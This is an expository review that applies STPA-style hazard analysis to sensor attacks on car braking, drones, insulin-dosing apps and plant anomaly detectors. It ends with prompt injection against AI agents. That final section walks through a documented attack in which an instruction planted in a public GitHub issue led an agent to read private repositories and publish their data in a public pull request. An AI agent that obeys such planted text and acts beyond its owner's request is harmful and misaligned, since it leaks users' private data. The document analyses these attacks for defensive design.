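Engineers at Mitsubishi Electric encountered that trade-off when they carried an analysis from a safety constraint through to a simulated crash. *Evaluation Framework for Performance Limitation of Autonomous Systems under Sensor Attack* (Shimizu, Suzuki and colleagues, 2021) describes the work in more detail than the later technical report, *Framework for Evaluating Sensor Attack Resistance* (Shimizu, Mori and colleagues, 2022). The engineers used STPA rather than STPA-Sec and introduced attackers only at the end.

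The study examined autonomous emergency braking (AEB), which warns the driver or applies the brakes when a collision is near, in a car with radar, cameras and lidar. Existing standards do not fully cover attacks on these sensors. ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), covers harm from the limits of sensors that have not failed, but leaves out security. ISO/SAE 21434 covers the management of vehicle security, but does not address particular sensor attacks. Electronic Design's *Why Current Safety Analysis Methods Fail at Covering Lethal System Designs* argues that SOTIF analyses also normally omit cases where a system has a wrong model of its surroundings, and recommends STPA for them.

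The control structure is very small. The AEB control unit sends brake commands to the vehicle, and the sensors are in the same box as the control unit. Shimizu and colleagues merged them for brevity, so the diagram cannot show whether a false detection came from the lens, the cable or the network.

They defined five safety constraints. One requires the car to brake within a set time when the nearest object ahead is closer than a set distance. Another forbids AEB from slowing the car when no collision would occur. Using the four types of unsafe control action, they identified 21 unsafe control actions, 14 of which concerned AEB. They analyzed one further, in which the unit does not send the brake command and the car collides without AEB activating.

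The team then used a standard list of hint words, such as missing or delayed feedback, to find 15 hazard scenarios. In one, AEB does not work because of "sensor failure". Next, they collected known attacks on the three kinds of sensor, sorted them into 11 types by effect, and matched each type to the scenarios it could cause. For example, an attacker might jam the radar so that it misses a pedestrian, or use an adversarial patch to make the camera miss one. This produced 102 attack scenarios.

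The count of 102 pairs mostly reflects the length of the list of known attacks. Fifteen scenarios and eleven attack types allow at most 165 pairs, and an attack missing from the list could not appear in the results. The patch is also classified as "sensor failure", although the camera would be working properly and the fault would lie in the detection network behind it.

The team's simulations combined a vehicle model with a virtual street. The radar used a conventional detection algorithm, and the camera used YOLO v2, a trained object detector. The team could run 278 variations of the Japanese and European crash-test scenarios. In the reported scenario, the car travels at 25 km/h towards a pedestrian who steps out from behind stationary vehicles, while a jammer ahead of the car transmits noise at its radar.

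With radar alone, the car was more likely to hit the pedestrian when the jammer was stronger or closer. Shimizu and colleagues say this proves the simulation valid, but it shows only that the trend runs in the expected direction. With the jammer 30 metres away, the radar detected the pedestrian only when the car was too close to stop. When the team added the camera's detections, the car stopped safely. Nobody was attacking the camera in that run, so the result supports using a second sensor against an attacker who can reach only one.

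The last test varied how many readings the software needs before it accepts a detection as real. Sensors report objects that are not there, so the software waits until the same object has appeared in at least M of N consecutive readings. The team compared 2 of 2 with 9 of 12 under jamming. Requiring 2 of 2 was generally safer, with fewer crashes, but the car sometimes braked too early, when there was no danger of hitting the pedestrian.

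If jamming wipes out every third reading, any 12 consecutive readings contain only 8 detections, so the 9-of-12 rule never confirms the pedestrian. The 2-of-2 rule does so as soon as two good readings arrive in a row. However, the 2-of-2 rule also makes it easier for an attacker to make the car brake for nothing, because it takes only two false readings instead of nine. The published comparison covers only jamming, so it does not establish that 2 of 2 is the better choice against every attack.

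The 2021 paper describes the early braking as uncomfortable. In the 2022 report, Shimizu and colleagues instead treated it as falling under the constraint against unnecessary braking. That reading is better because a car that brakes hard on a clear road may be hit from behind. If the analysts had written down only the constraint that the car must brake in time, the 2-of-2 rule would have looked like a plain improvement.

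### What half a second costs

If a sensor reports every 70 milliseconds, the seven extra readings between two and nine take about half a second. The distance a car needs to stop is

*d = v·t + v²/(2a)*

where *v* is its speed, *t* the delay before braking starts and *a* the rate at which it slows. Take *a* as 7 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road. At 25 km/h, or 6.9 metres per second, braking alone takes 3.4 metres. Half a second of delay adds 3.5 metres and doubles the total.

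The last column of the table assumes that without the delay the car would have stopped just short of the pedestrian.

| Speed | Braking distance | Added by a 0.5 s delay | Speed on reaching the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 km/h | 3.4 m | 3.5 m | 25 km/h |
| 50 km/h | 13.8 m | 6.9 m | about 35 km/h |
| 100 km/h | 55.1 m | 13.9 m | about 50 km/h |

At 25 km/h the car reaches the pedestrian before the brakes come on. An attacker therefore only needs to delay detection briefly at the right moment, not hide the pedestrian completely. The constraint also has to specify a time, because a late detection would satisfy "AEB must detect pedestrians".

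### Analyses of other vehicles and drones

In *Automating Vehicle SOA Threat Analysis Using a Model-Based Methodology*, Dantas, Barner and colleagues (2023) examined Apollo, Baidu's open-source self-driving system. They used plain STPA to find 21 loss scenarios and passed these to a threat analysis under ISO/SAE 21434. In one scenario, the planning software sends an erroneous trajectory to the control software, and the car comes too close to other objects. A program then searched a model of Apollo's architecture for routes an attacker could use to cause such scenarios. In little more than a second, it found 246 attack paths, 152 of them from outside the vehicle through entry points such as lidar, cameras, radar and GPS. The GPS paths matter because other researchers had shown that GPS spoofing can shift a vehicle's position even when the software combines several sensors, as noted in the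 technical report on the same work (2022).

Each path is a route through a diagram, and Dantas and colleagues did not try the attacks on a vehicle. One group of paths led them to a flaw in the code. Apollo's software sets the state of a traffic light from the camera images, then overwrites it with any valid message from roadside equipment. An attacker who forges that message could make the car drive through a red light that its cameras had recognised correctly. Dantas and colleagues suggest comparing the two sources and, if they differ, alerting the driver or moving to a safe state. The flaw lay in how the software combined the camera and roadside data, so they found it without looking inside any neural network. However, the digital signatures they propose against attackers inside the vehicle's network would not protect against a doctored sign.

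STPA-Sec itself appears more often in work on drones. In *MISSION AWARE*, Bakirtzis, Carter and colleagues (2017) applied it to a small reconnaissance drone after interviewing people in the roles of commanders, designers and analysts. Commanders cared more about the pictures than the aircraft, so the worst loss was harm to troops or equipment from wrong or missing information. The hazards were absent information, inaccurate information, and loss of control in an unacceptable area. The team traced a path from known software flaws linked to the GPS unit, through the flight controller, to the loss of control.

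One constraint in the drone analysis requires the control surfaces to move only on authentic commands from the flight control system. This stops forged commands but not forged GPS signals, which give the flight control system a false position estimate and lead it to send an authentic command in the wrong direction. An analyst who treats the position estimate separately from the command would add a constraint on the position data. The drone carried no trained model, and the threat to its GPS did not depend on one.

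*A STPA-Sec Case Study* (2020) used STPA-Sec to derive early security requirements for a hypothetical small drone. Ghosh applied the method to a camera's object classifier in a dissertation on cyber-physical security, and Walsh and colleagues used it in their drone-swarm exercise.

Recent work on cars mostly uses methods other than STPA-Sec. Omnex's *Using STAMP for the Modeling and Control of AV Fleets* (2026) applies plain STPA to fleets with remote operators. Its losses include blocking emergency responders, and one of its unsafe control actions is timid driving. It requires only that the reliability and delay of perception be "acceptable", which is too vague to test. Pavlitska and colleagues combine the hazard and threat assessments of two automotive standards instead of using STPA. They examine how an attacker could exploit each of five weaknesses in the neural network, including poor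 performance on unfamiliar data and sensitivity to small changes in the input. In one threat, a sticker on a vehicle makes the network report an empty road. They rate the risk as high and the attack as moderately feasible, but these ratings are judgements that they did not test experimentally.

### Unsafe control actions in common

These analyses share a short list of dangerous commands, although some call these "hazards" or "loss scenarios" instead of "unsafe control actions". *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent* (2018) adds a case without an attacker. It applied STPA to openpilot and injected faults. In one simulation, faulty radar data made the car stop braking too soon.

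| Unsafe control action | False estimate behind it | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| No brake command with a person or vehicle ahead | The path is clear | Shimizu and colleagues; Pavlitska and colleagues |
| A brake command on a clear road | Something is in the way | Shimizu and colleagues; Pavlitska and colleagues |
| Acceleration towards a vehicle close ahead | The gap is larger than it is | Zhou and colleagues |
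| Braking that starts too late or ends too soon | The object is farther away, or has gone | *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent*; Pavlitska and colleagues |
| A steering or flight command that leads to the wrong place | The vehicle is somewhere else | Bakirtzis and colleagues; Dantas and colleagues |

None of these commands is specific to machine learning, and a human driver in fog could give most of them, so the list is likely to stay useful as the networks change. Learned perception changes the causes of the commands, but most of the analyses do not trace those causes inside the network.

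| Analysis | Method | Treatment of the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Shimizu and colleagues | Plain STPA, then simulation | A box in the analysis; a working detector in the simulator |
| Dantas and colleagues | Plain STPA, then ISO/SAE 21434 | A box |
| *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent* | Plain STPA, then fault injection | A box |
| Omnex | Plain STPA | A box |
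| Zhou and colleagues | Control-theoretic hazard analysis, then attacks | A box in the hazard analysis; the attack computes image changes that fool the network |
| Bakirtzis and colleagues | STPA-Sec | No trained model present |
| Pavlitska and colleagues | Hazard and threat assessment from ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434 | Examined through five known weaknesses |

Modeling perception as a box was enough to find the traffic-light flaw and to show that a second sensor helps against a jammer. It does not show which adversarial patches would work or how often, so the analysts have to assume that some patch will work and design the vehicle accordingly.

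Checking a network's estimates against other sensors becomes harder as networks take over more of the driving. *UniSTPA* (2025) extends STPA to end-to-end driving, in which learned software handles everything from sensor data to driving decisions, and observes that earlier studies concentrated on separate modules. The network in openpilot still produces 6,472 output values, including the positions of lane lines and of vehicles ahead, so engineers can compare its estimate of the distance to a vehicle with the radar's. If a network produced only steering and pedal commands, engineers would have no distance estimate from it to compare.

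## False data fed to medical devices and industrial plants

A car can check its camera against its radar, but an app that recommends insulin doses may get a patient's blood glucose from only one meter, which another company made and the patient connected at home. If the meter or anything between it and the app supplies a false number, even a sound model can recommend a harmful dose. Industrial plants have many more sensors, and some run a trained detector that looks for anomalies in the readings, but the detector relies on the same data that an attacker may have falsified.

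### From a false reading to a dose of insulin

People with diabetes take insulin to lower their blood glucose. Too little insulin leaves it high, and too much can push it below about 70 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), a state called hypoglycaemia that can be life-threatening. *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems* (Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2024) describes a blood glucose management system with the following control loop.

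| Element | Role | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose meter | Sensor | Readings, over Bluetooth, to the phone |
| Phone app | Relay and display | Readings, meals and past doses to the cloud; the recommended dose to the patient or pump |
| Trained model in the cloud | Controller | A recommended dose |
| Patient | Second controller | A decision to take the dose or not |
| Insulin pump | Actuator | Insulin |
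| Patient's body | Controlled process | The glucose that the meter measures |

From recent readings, doses and meals, the model predicts the patient's glucose 30 or 60 minutes ahead, and the app bases its dose on the prediction. A simple fixed rule shows what a false reading does to such a loop:

*dose = (reading − target) / s*

Here *s* is the amount by which one unit of insulin lowers the patient's glucose. Suppose the reading equals the true glucose plus an error *e*. The dose then lowers the true glucose by *reading − target*, which leaves it at *target − e* whatever the patient's starting level, as long as the reading is above the target. With a target of 120 mg/dL, a reading that is 60 mg/dL too high takes the patient down to 60 mg/dL, which is hypoglycaemic. The dose would have been correct if the reading had been accurate. A trained model has no such simple formula, but the error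 would normally push the dose in the same direction.

The *Handbook*'s four types give at least these unsafe control actions for the model, each with a false picture of the patient behind it.

| Unsafe control action | False picture behind it |
|---|---|
| Recommends no insulin while glucose is dangerously high | Readings are too low |
| Recommends insulin while glucose is normal or low | Readings are too high |
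| Recommends insulin long after a dangerous rise began | Readings arrive late |
| Continues an infusion after glucose has returned to normal | Readings are stuck at an earlier high value |

Elnawawy and colleagues assumed that the pump and the cloud server were secure. Their attacker reached the readings through a known weakness in the Bluetooth link between the meter and the phone. They based the example on a commercial app, Dreamed Advisor Pro, but attacked a published glucose predictor because the app's maker does not disclose its model. The experiment shows that an attacker can mislead this kind of model through its meter, but not how the commercial app would respond.

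False readings have to look physiologically plausible, or the system may reject them. An attacker who can read the patient's meal times and latest doses from the phone can choose plausible ones. A flaw that only exposes the phone's data seems minor by itself, but it becomes serious when the patient's meter also has a flaw that lets someone change its readings. Elnawawy and colleagues therefore argue that manufacturers must assess the connected system as a whole.

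That is difficult when the patient assembles the system. Dreamed Advisor Pro works with nine models of continuous glucose monitor and with every ordinary meter that has regulatory approval, and it runs on whatever phone the patient owns. During design, the analyst can draw boxes for the meter and the phone but can't know which devices patients will use. A constraint on the app, such as a limit on the total dose it may recommend in a few hours, covers every combination of devices, whereas meter manufacturers can choose whether to follow a constraint on the Bluetooth link.

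The patient is a weaker safeguard than the diagram suggests, because the phone displays the same false reading that misled the model. A patient who feels unwell may test again with a second meter, but not while asleep. Still, there is usually a person between the learned model and the pump. Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2025) reported in *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* that the fully automated insulin systems on the market did not yet use machine learning, although they expected some systems to adopt it soon.

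### Eleven devices out of fifteen

Mitra and colleagues list 15 devices that use trained models and have approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They report that 11 are susceptible to false data injection. Five of the 15 manage diabetes. Others look for cancer in tissue samples, detect irregular heartbeats or monitor nerves during spinal surgery. The worst consequences range from loss of vision to death.

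For each device, the reviewers looked for a published attack on the type of model it uses and for a way to reach the model's inputs through someone else's equipment. The 11 seem to be the devices for which the table cites a specific known flaw in that equipment, such as the phone's operating system or a hospital image server. The other four entries name only a general route, such as Bluetooth or the internet. "Susceptible" therefore means that an attacker could plausibly combine two published weaknesses, not that anyone has attacked the device. The other four devices are not necessarily safe. For one of them, the One Drop glucose system, a search tool built by the same group later found a published attack that alters mealtime readings on a similar system.

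The count is also harder to generalise because the reviewers had to guess the model type, which manufacturers often keep confidential, in at least seven of the 15 devices. They also chose devices for variety and available information, so 11 out of 15 is not an estimate of the share among the more than 1,000 devices that the FDA had authorised by December 2024.

Accidental false data is much better documented. Mitra and colleagues found over 1,460 adverse event reports for devices with trained models between 2015 and 2024, about 92 per cent of them malfunctions and 7.8 per cent injuries. Roughly 61 per cent of the reported problems involved poor or inaccurate inputs and readings, or false negative results. One recall affected more than 126,000 units of a glucose app that could log the same reading twice. An attacker could give a dosing model a similarly false history by replaying old readings,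 so the manufacturer would want to catch repeated readings whatever their cause.

Manufacturers' documents show little sign of this kind of analysis. The public summaries that Mitra and colleagues inspected described either no method of assessing security risk or an inadequate one for more than 65 per cent of the devices. No summary from before 2014 mentioned such an assessment, though mentions have since become more common.

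### Tools for finding the entry points

The group built several tools for the analysis. A template provides a standard control structure for a medical device with a trained model, which the analyst adapts. Two questionnaires then cover which outside devices can connect to the medical device and what technology each contains. A program called MedAIScout searches research papers for attacks on the type of model the device uses, and it found relevant attacks for four of the five devices tested. Other programs search databases of known software flaws, recalls and adverse events.

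A language model combines this material into attack scenarios. Mitra and colleagues demonstrated this on d-Nav, an app that recommends insulin doses. They chose hypoglycaemia as the hazard and "injecting excess insulin" as the control action, and assumed that the patient's Wi-Fi router had a known, unpatched flaw. The model produced a nine-step scenario in which the attacker enters the home network, alters the glucose readings on their way to the cloud, and causes an excessive dose.

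The scenario clearly traces the path from the flaw to the patient, which most lists of software flaws do not do. However, it covers only the second row of the table of unsafe control actions above. Its steps are also slightly out of order, since the attacker sends the false reading in step five but calculates it in step six. An analyst would notice the mistake, but it suggests that the language model was filling in a familiar outline more than working through this system.

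### How SAMD automates the search

*SAMD* (Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) automates more of the process. The manufacturer, who knows what the device is for, defines the losses, hazards and control actions. The tool then searches for hostile causes, the step where the *Handbook* gives analysts the least help. An analyst supplies a control structure, a description of the device and the known attacks on its type of model, and SAMD works in three stages.

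1. The first stage reads the device's documents and extracts the technologies they mention, such as a communication protocol or an operating system. It uses two language-processing models and discards any term that does not literally appear in the text.
2. The second stage searches the CVE database of known flaws for each technology and fetches the ten newest records. A language model, GPT-4o, then decides whether each flaw could plausibly let an attacker insert or change the data that reaches the trained model.
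3. In the third stage, GPT-4o writes a scenario for each relevant flaw under five fixed headings, from reconnaissance to the effect on the patient.

Hallajiyan and colleagues tried SAMD on five devices cleared by the FDA. The first stage found all 30 technologies in the documents. The second fetched 165 records and selected 57 as relevant. People confirmed 36 of those 57, a precision of 63.2 per cent. The researchers then had GPT-4o write scenarios for the 36 confirmed flaws and reported an average accuracy of 95.3 per cent.

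The numbers of correct scenarios in the table follow from the accuracy that they report for each device.

| Device | Purpose | Records selected | Confirmed | Correct scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d-Nav | Recommends insulin doses | 9 | 4 | 4 of 4 |
| ABMD | Measures bone density in CT scans | 8 | 6 | 6 of 6 |
| IDx-DR | Detects diabetic eye disease | 22 | 17 | 13 of 17 |
| KIDScore D3 | Helps select embryos for transfer | 1 | 1 | 1 of 1 |
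| Oxehealth Vital Signs | Measures pulse and breathing from video | 17 | 8 | 8 of 8 |
| All five | | 57 | 36 | 32 of 36 |

### What SAMD's figures mean

The 95.3 per cent is the average of five percentages, one for each device, so the single scenario for KIDScore counts as much as the 17 for IDx-DR, which included all four errors. Pooling the scenarios gives 32 correct out of 36, or about 89 per cent, which is a better estimate of how often a scenario is correct. A manufacturer whose device has many connected technologies, as IDx-DR does, may get a lower rate.

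Both figures also exclude the second stage's mistakes, because people removed the 21 irrelevant records before GPT-4o wrote any scenarios. Without that check, the tool would produce 57 scenarios, and about 56 per cent would be sound if the 21 based on irrelevant flaws are useless. For d-Nav, only four of the nine selected records were relevant. Even so, the tool can save work, since rejecting a bad scenario is quicker than writing a good one, but an analyst still has to read every scenario.

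Missing a relevant flaw is worse than including an irrelevant one, because nobody will review the missed flaw. SAMD rejected 108 of the 165 records. Hallajiyan and colleagues checked a random 22 of these and found none that was relevant, which they describe as 100 per cent recall within the sample. The sample is too small to support much of a conclusion about the rest. If SAMD had wrongly rejected five relevant records, a random sample of 22 would miss them all almost a third of the time. If it had wrongly rejected 12, the sample would still miss them all about one time in 18, and SAMD's overall recall would be only 75 per cent (36 of 48 relevant records).

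This check also covers only the records that the search fetched. Because the search takes the ten newest for each technology, 35 of the 36 confirmed flaws dated from 2025. A list of recent flaws is useful to a manufacturer that keeps its software up to date, but hospitals and patients often keep equipment for years. Mitra and colleagues note that the retinal camera used with IDx-DR comes with a computer running Windows 7, whose older flaws could easily fall outside the ten newest. A better language model would probably judge relevance more accurately, but the older records would still be missing from the search results.

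The judges were also language models, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They checked whether each step was consistent with the device and the flaw, and a scenario passed only if both accepted every step. This rule is strict, but it tests only whether a scenario is coherent, and nobody tried the attacks on a device. The judges may also make the same factual mistakes as the model that wrote the scenarios, especially o3, which comes from the same company. People checked only five scenarios, one per device, when choosing between three language models. They found 96.2 per cent of GPT-4o's steps correct. This measure is more lenient than the judges' rule, because a scenario with one bad step in five still scores 80 per cent.

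The most important gap is probably in the second-stage instructions, under which GPT-4o must reject any flaw that only discloses information or only interrupts a service. A flaw that blocks glucose readings can delay a dose, so the filter discards causes of the first and third unsafe control actions in the table. Rejecting every flaw that only discloses information also repeats the device-by-device assessment that Elnawawy and colleagues warned about, since reading the phone's data lets an attacker choose plausible glucose values.

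Hallajiyan and colleagues also estimate that a person would need five and a half hours for IDx-DR, while they report that SAMD took about three minutes. SAMD's run would be closer to nine minutes by their own times per record, which is still much faster than a person. Neither figure includes the final human review they recommend, which will take up most of an analyst's time.

### An anomaly detector as a source of feedback

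Learned components in industry have had less attention. There appears to be no published STPA-Sec analysis of a learned controller in a water, power, chemical or nuclear plant. In related work, *FY25 Security Inclusive Model-Based Systems Engineering Project* (Eggers, Sinha Roy and colleagues, 2025) combines STPA with security-minded engineering in the design of a microreactor application. The closest published case, *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026), tests anomaly detectors rather than controllers. The test disturbances came from an STPA of a real facility, which used a security extension in the style of STPA-SafeSec.

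An anomaly detector learns what a plant's normal readings look like and raises an alarm when new readings differ. It usually alerts an operator, who decides whether to intervene, and sends no commands to the plant itself. In a control structure, both an alarm and the absence of one are therefore feedback to the operator. Each kind of wrong feedback becomes dangerous through what the operator does in response.

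| Detector output | What the operator comes to believe | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm during an attack | The plant is normal | Leaves the plant running in a dangerous state |
| A false alarm | The plant is under attack | Shuts down or overrides a healthy plant |
| A late alarm | The trouble has only just begun | Intervenes after the damage is done |
| So many alarms that operators ignore them | This alarm is as empty as the others | Dismisses the one that is real |

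If an alarm shuts down the plant without an operator's involvement, the detector is a controller, and its outputs can be unsafe control actions.

### Eleven detectors on a sodium loop

The facility in Blakely's study circulates liquid sodium, which some reactor designs use as a coolant, and has 143 data channels. Blakely derived nine disturbances from the STPA, including slow sensor drift, small changes to settings that imitate an operator, and the replay of old readings. Blakely added all nine to recorded data from the facility, and seven to data from a standard computer simulation of a chemical plant, which lacked the equipment for the other two. Blakely then tested whether eleven detectors could recognise the altered data. The main comparison used disturbances that went beyond the usual readings but stayed within the plant's permitted range, so a simple limit alarm would not go off.

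An operator can make a detector catch more attacks by accepting more false alarms, so Blakely fixed the false-alarm rate first. A detector that checks the plant every 30 seconds makes 2,880 decisions a day. If it wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of normal samples, it raises about three false alarms in that time, and at 1 per cent it raises about 29. The table gives the share of altered samples that the best detector of each kind flagged at the 0.1 per cent rate, for five of the disturbances. "Classical" means older statistical methods, and "neural" means the two neural networks in the test.

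| Disturbance | Classical, real loop | Neural, real loop | Classical, simulation | Neural, simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor drift | 100% | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| Control loop driven towards instability | 100% | 1% | 100% | 90% |
| Imitation of an operator | 100% | 12% | 100% | 1% |
| Oscillation in the flow | 6% | 1% | 100% | 34% |
| Replay of old readings | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In simulation, a neural detector caught every sample of sensor drift, but on the real loop it flagged only a tenth of them. Even the classical detectors barely detected the flow oscillation. An analyst who lists a detector as a safeguard therefore needs test results from the plant being analyzed.

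All the detectors missed the replay at this setting, which is unsurprising because the replayed readings are genuine except for their timing. An authenticated timestamp on each reading would help more here than a better detector.

Detectors missed other attacks because of what they measure. One of the classical methods measures how quickly readings change. Readings from a sensor frozen at a false value change less than those from a healthy one, so this method ranked the frozen sensor as less suspicious than normal data. Several methods that measure the level of the readings found it easily. Adding a second detector that also measures rates of change would provide little extra protection.

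Blakely (2026), in *Physics-Bounded Robustness Evaluation of Anomaly Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, had predicted in April that the main kinds of detector would be insensitive to disturbances in which each reading looks plausible. The neural detectors fit that prediction fairly well, but classical methods caught seven of the nine disturbances on the real loop. An earlier Argonne study, *A Comprehensive AI-Driven Cybersecurity Framework for Advanced Nuclear Reactor Control Systems* (Blakely, Li and colleagues, 2025), tested four detectors and found that a gradual loss of sensor precision was the hardest attack to detect. In the later study, the best classical detector flagged every sample of that attack. How hard an attack is to detect evidently depends a great deal on which detectors researchers test.

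The percentages are shares of individual samples, but a plant may need only one alarm to notice an attack. If an attacker alters every reading for an hour, a detector that flags 6 per cent of the 120 altered samples raises about seven alarms. It would raise three in a whole normal day, so an attentive operator might well notice. The study gives good evidence about missed samples and false alarms, but not about late alarms, because the percentages don't show when the first alarm comes.

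Three false alarms a day may also be too many. If a plant suffers one real attack a year, its operators will see about a thousand false alarms for each true one. Security centres that monitor computer networks have the same difficulty. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) surveys 119 publications on using AI to filter, rank and combine alerts so that analysts do not become numb to them. In a control structure, such a filter is another learned component between the plant and the operator, and it can suppress a true alarm, so an STPA-Sec analyst would have to examine it with the same four rows as the detector.

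Blakely's results probably overstate the detectors' performance in one respect, because none of the disturbances adapted to them. An attacker who could query a detector could keep changing the false data until the alarms stopped. The loop was in a steady state in over 96 per cent of the recorded segments, and none contained a startup or shutdown. Blakely expects neural detectors to do comparatively better during such changes, when a fixed statistical description of "normal" no longer works, but could not test that with these recordings.

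### Attacks on models of reactors

Researchers have attacked learned components for nuclear plants, though on test systems. Spirito, Gomez and colleagues (2022), in *Autonomous System Subversion Tactics*, gave six attack scenarios to teams at the Georgia Institute of Technology and Idaho State University. The scenarios included data poisoning, adversarial inputs and attempts to infer a model's contents. Each team subverted a trained model, and some of the subverted models misclassified plant transients, changes such as a pump stopping or a sudden drop in electrical load. An autonomous control system acting on such an error might shut down a healthy reactor or fail to respond to a real fault.

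Idaho National Laboratory followed this with a simulated attack on the settings that govern how a reactor's forecasting model trains. In *Protecting and Defending against Autonomous Control Systems and Digital Twin Cyber Attacks*, Spirito, Zhang and Hossain (2023) found in simulation that a control scheme that watches for and corrects changes to these settings could defend the model. They made the strong assumption that the attacker already had access to the training data.

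Given these results, a loss scenario in which an attacker makes the model misread the plant is hard to dismiss as merely theoretical. The results don't show how easily an outsider could gain the access needed for such an attack, and a real plant also has safety systems that don't depend on the model. The Idaho researchers started from types of attack, so their work also doesn't show which misreadings would matter most for the plant. An STPA-Sec analysis would start with that question.

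### An illustration with a learned controller

The following example is an illustration, not a published analysis. It uses the *cold trap* from the sodium test loop in Blakely and colleagues' study, which cools some of the sodium so that impurities crystallise and stay behind. Too little cooling leaves impurities in the sodium, while too much makes the sodium itself solidify in the loop. Suppose that a trained model sets the cooling based on several temperature sensors, and that a trained anomaly detector monitors the same sensors for the operator.

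The losses are damage to the loop and sodium too impure to use. The hazards are sodium too warm for the trap to purify (H-1) and sodium cold enough to solidify (H-2).

| Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|
| The model does not increase cooling while the trap is too warm to collect impurities | H-1 |
| The model increases cooling while the sodium is already close to its freezing point | H-2 |
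| The model increases cooling too long after the trap has warmed up | H-1 |
| The model keeps cooling hard after the sodium has reached its target temperature | H-2 |

In the second row, the target is 120°C, and sodium freezes at about 98°C. An attacker who has compromised the channel from the sensors makes all the readings drift upwards together by one degree an hour. The model adds cooling until the readings return to 120°C. As in the insulin example, the true temperature is then the target minus the error, so the sodium starts to solidify after 22 hours.

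Throughout those hours, the temperature readings stay close to 120 because the model keeps bringing them back. A detector that checks only whether the temperatures look normal finds almost nothing, and the operator takes the lack of alarms to mean that all is well. The only visible symptom is that the model needs more and more cooling to hold an apparently constant temperature. Blakely's tests could not capture this effect because they inserted the false values into stored recordings, and no controller reacted to them.

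The attack suggests two constraints. First, a separate temperature switch, wired directly to the cooling equipment, must stop the cooling when the temperature falls below 105°C, whatever the model commands. Second, the detector must compare the reported cooling with the reported temperatures to detect when one changes without the other. The first constraint is stronger, because an attacker who can also falsify the reported cooling could make it match the false temperatures.

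Neither constraint deals fully with H-1. If the readings drift downwards, the model reduces the cooling, the trap warms up and the impurities stay in the sodium. A low-temperature switch would never trip. The plant would need to measure the impurities directly, with an instrument that does not share a channel with the temperature sensors.

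## Prompt injection and poisoned tool outputs as control paths

False readings of sodium temperature can mislead a plant's controller, but they cannot change whose orders it follows, because the controller treats every number on a sensor channel as a measurement. An AI agent, meaning a language model that can use tools on its own, receives its readings as text, which can also contain orders. An attacker who controls a web page, an email or a tool's output can therefore command the agent as well as misinform it.

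### Commands and feedback in one stream

STPA diagrams show commands and feedback as separate arrows, and in an aircraft's Autobrake system they are also physically separate. Pilots arm the system with a switch, while wheel speed comes from a sensor, so a wheel-speed reading, whether true or forged, cannot arm it.

A language model takes a single input, a long sequence of text. The program around the model assembles this text from the developer's instructions, the user's request, the steps so far and the tool outputs. The program usually labels these parts, and developers train models to give a user's words more authority than a web page's. The labels influence what the model does next, but they don't constrain it the way separate wires constrain Autobrake.

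Designers also can't just tell the agent to ignore all outside instructions. If a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug that a stranger reported, the report has to affect what the agent does, since it may name the file to change and the steps that reproduce the bug. The agent should follow the report in some respects but not others, depending on what the programmer wanted.

To adapt the method, the analyst can treat every arrow that brings text to the model as both feedback and a possible command. The analyst then asks how the text could be false, which is the *Handbook*'s question about feedback, and what the agent could do if it obeyed the text.

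### The agent as designed and as attacked

In the intended control structure, the user at the top sends requests to the model. The model sends commands to its tools, and the tools act on files, accounts and websites. Results return along the same path. Many agents also have a memory, where the model saves notes for later sessions. Outside content, such as web pages and other people's messages, is at the bottom and has no authority.

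| Arrow | As designed | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| User to model | Requests and approvals | The same, but no longer the only commands |
| Model to tools | Commands that serve the user's request | Commands that serve the attacker's |
| Outside content to model, through a tool | Feedback | A command from whoever wrote the content |
| Model to memory | Notes for later | A stored copy of the attacker's command |
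| Memory to model | Feedback about earlier sessions | The attacker's command again |
| Model to user | A report of what the agent did | A report that leaves out the attack |

The attacker becomes an unplanned controller at the bottom of the control diagram. Their command reaches the model as feedback, and the agent carries it out by sending ordinary commands to the user's accounts. Leveson designed STPA to find accidents like this, which can happen even when every component works as its makers intended.

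### How an agent published its owner's private data

GitHub is a website that hosts programming projects in public or private *repositories*. Anybody can file an *issue*, such as a bug report, on a public repository, and anybody can read its *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to the project. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes how researchers at the Zurich security company used these features to make an agent leak private data. They ran the attack on demonstration repositories, so it had no real victim.

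The agent was Anthropic's Claude Desktop application running Claude 4 Opus, a very recent model at the time. It reached GitHub through GitHub's own server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects models to outside tools. The account held several private repositories and a public one containing a simple Pacman game. The attack took five steps.

1. The researchers, in the role of the attacker, filed an issue on the Pacman repository that contained instructions for an agent.
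2. The owner asked the agent to look at the repository's open issues.
3. The agent fetched the issues, including the planted one.
4. The agent read data from the private repositories.
5. The agent opened a pull request on the Pacman repository that contained private data, including the owner's salary and plan to move to South America.

The loss is the disclosure of private information. The unsafe control action is "the agent publishes private repository data in a public pull request when the owner has not asked for it". This is the second of the *Handbook*'s types, a command given in a situation that makes it hazardous, since opening a pull request is normally a useful thing for a coding agent to do. The pull request also gave the attacker feedback, so the attacker, an unplanned controller, had a complete control loop.

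The agent's process model may have been wrong about who was giving orders, so that the agent acted on a stranger's text as though the owner had asked for the work. Or the agent may have identified the source of the text correctly but treated the instruction as part of the job. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for this kind of attack, reports that GPT-5 often treated planted instructions as prerequisites of the user's task and carried out both. An analyst can't settle which explanation is right by reading the model's weights, so the constraint should hold under either.

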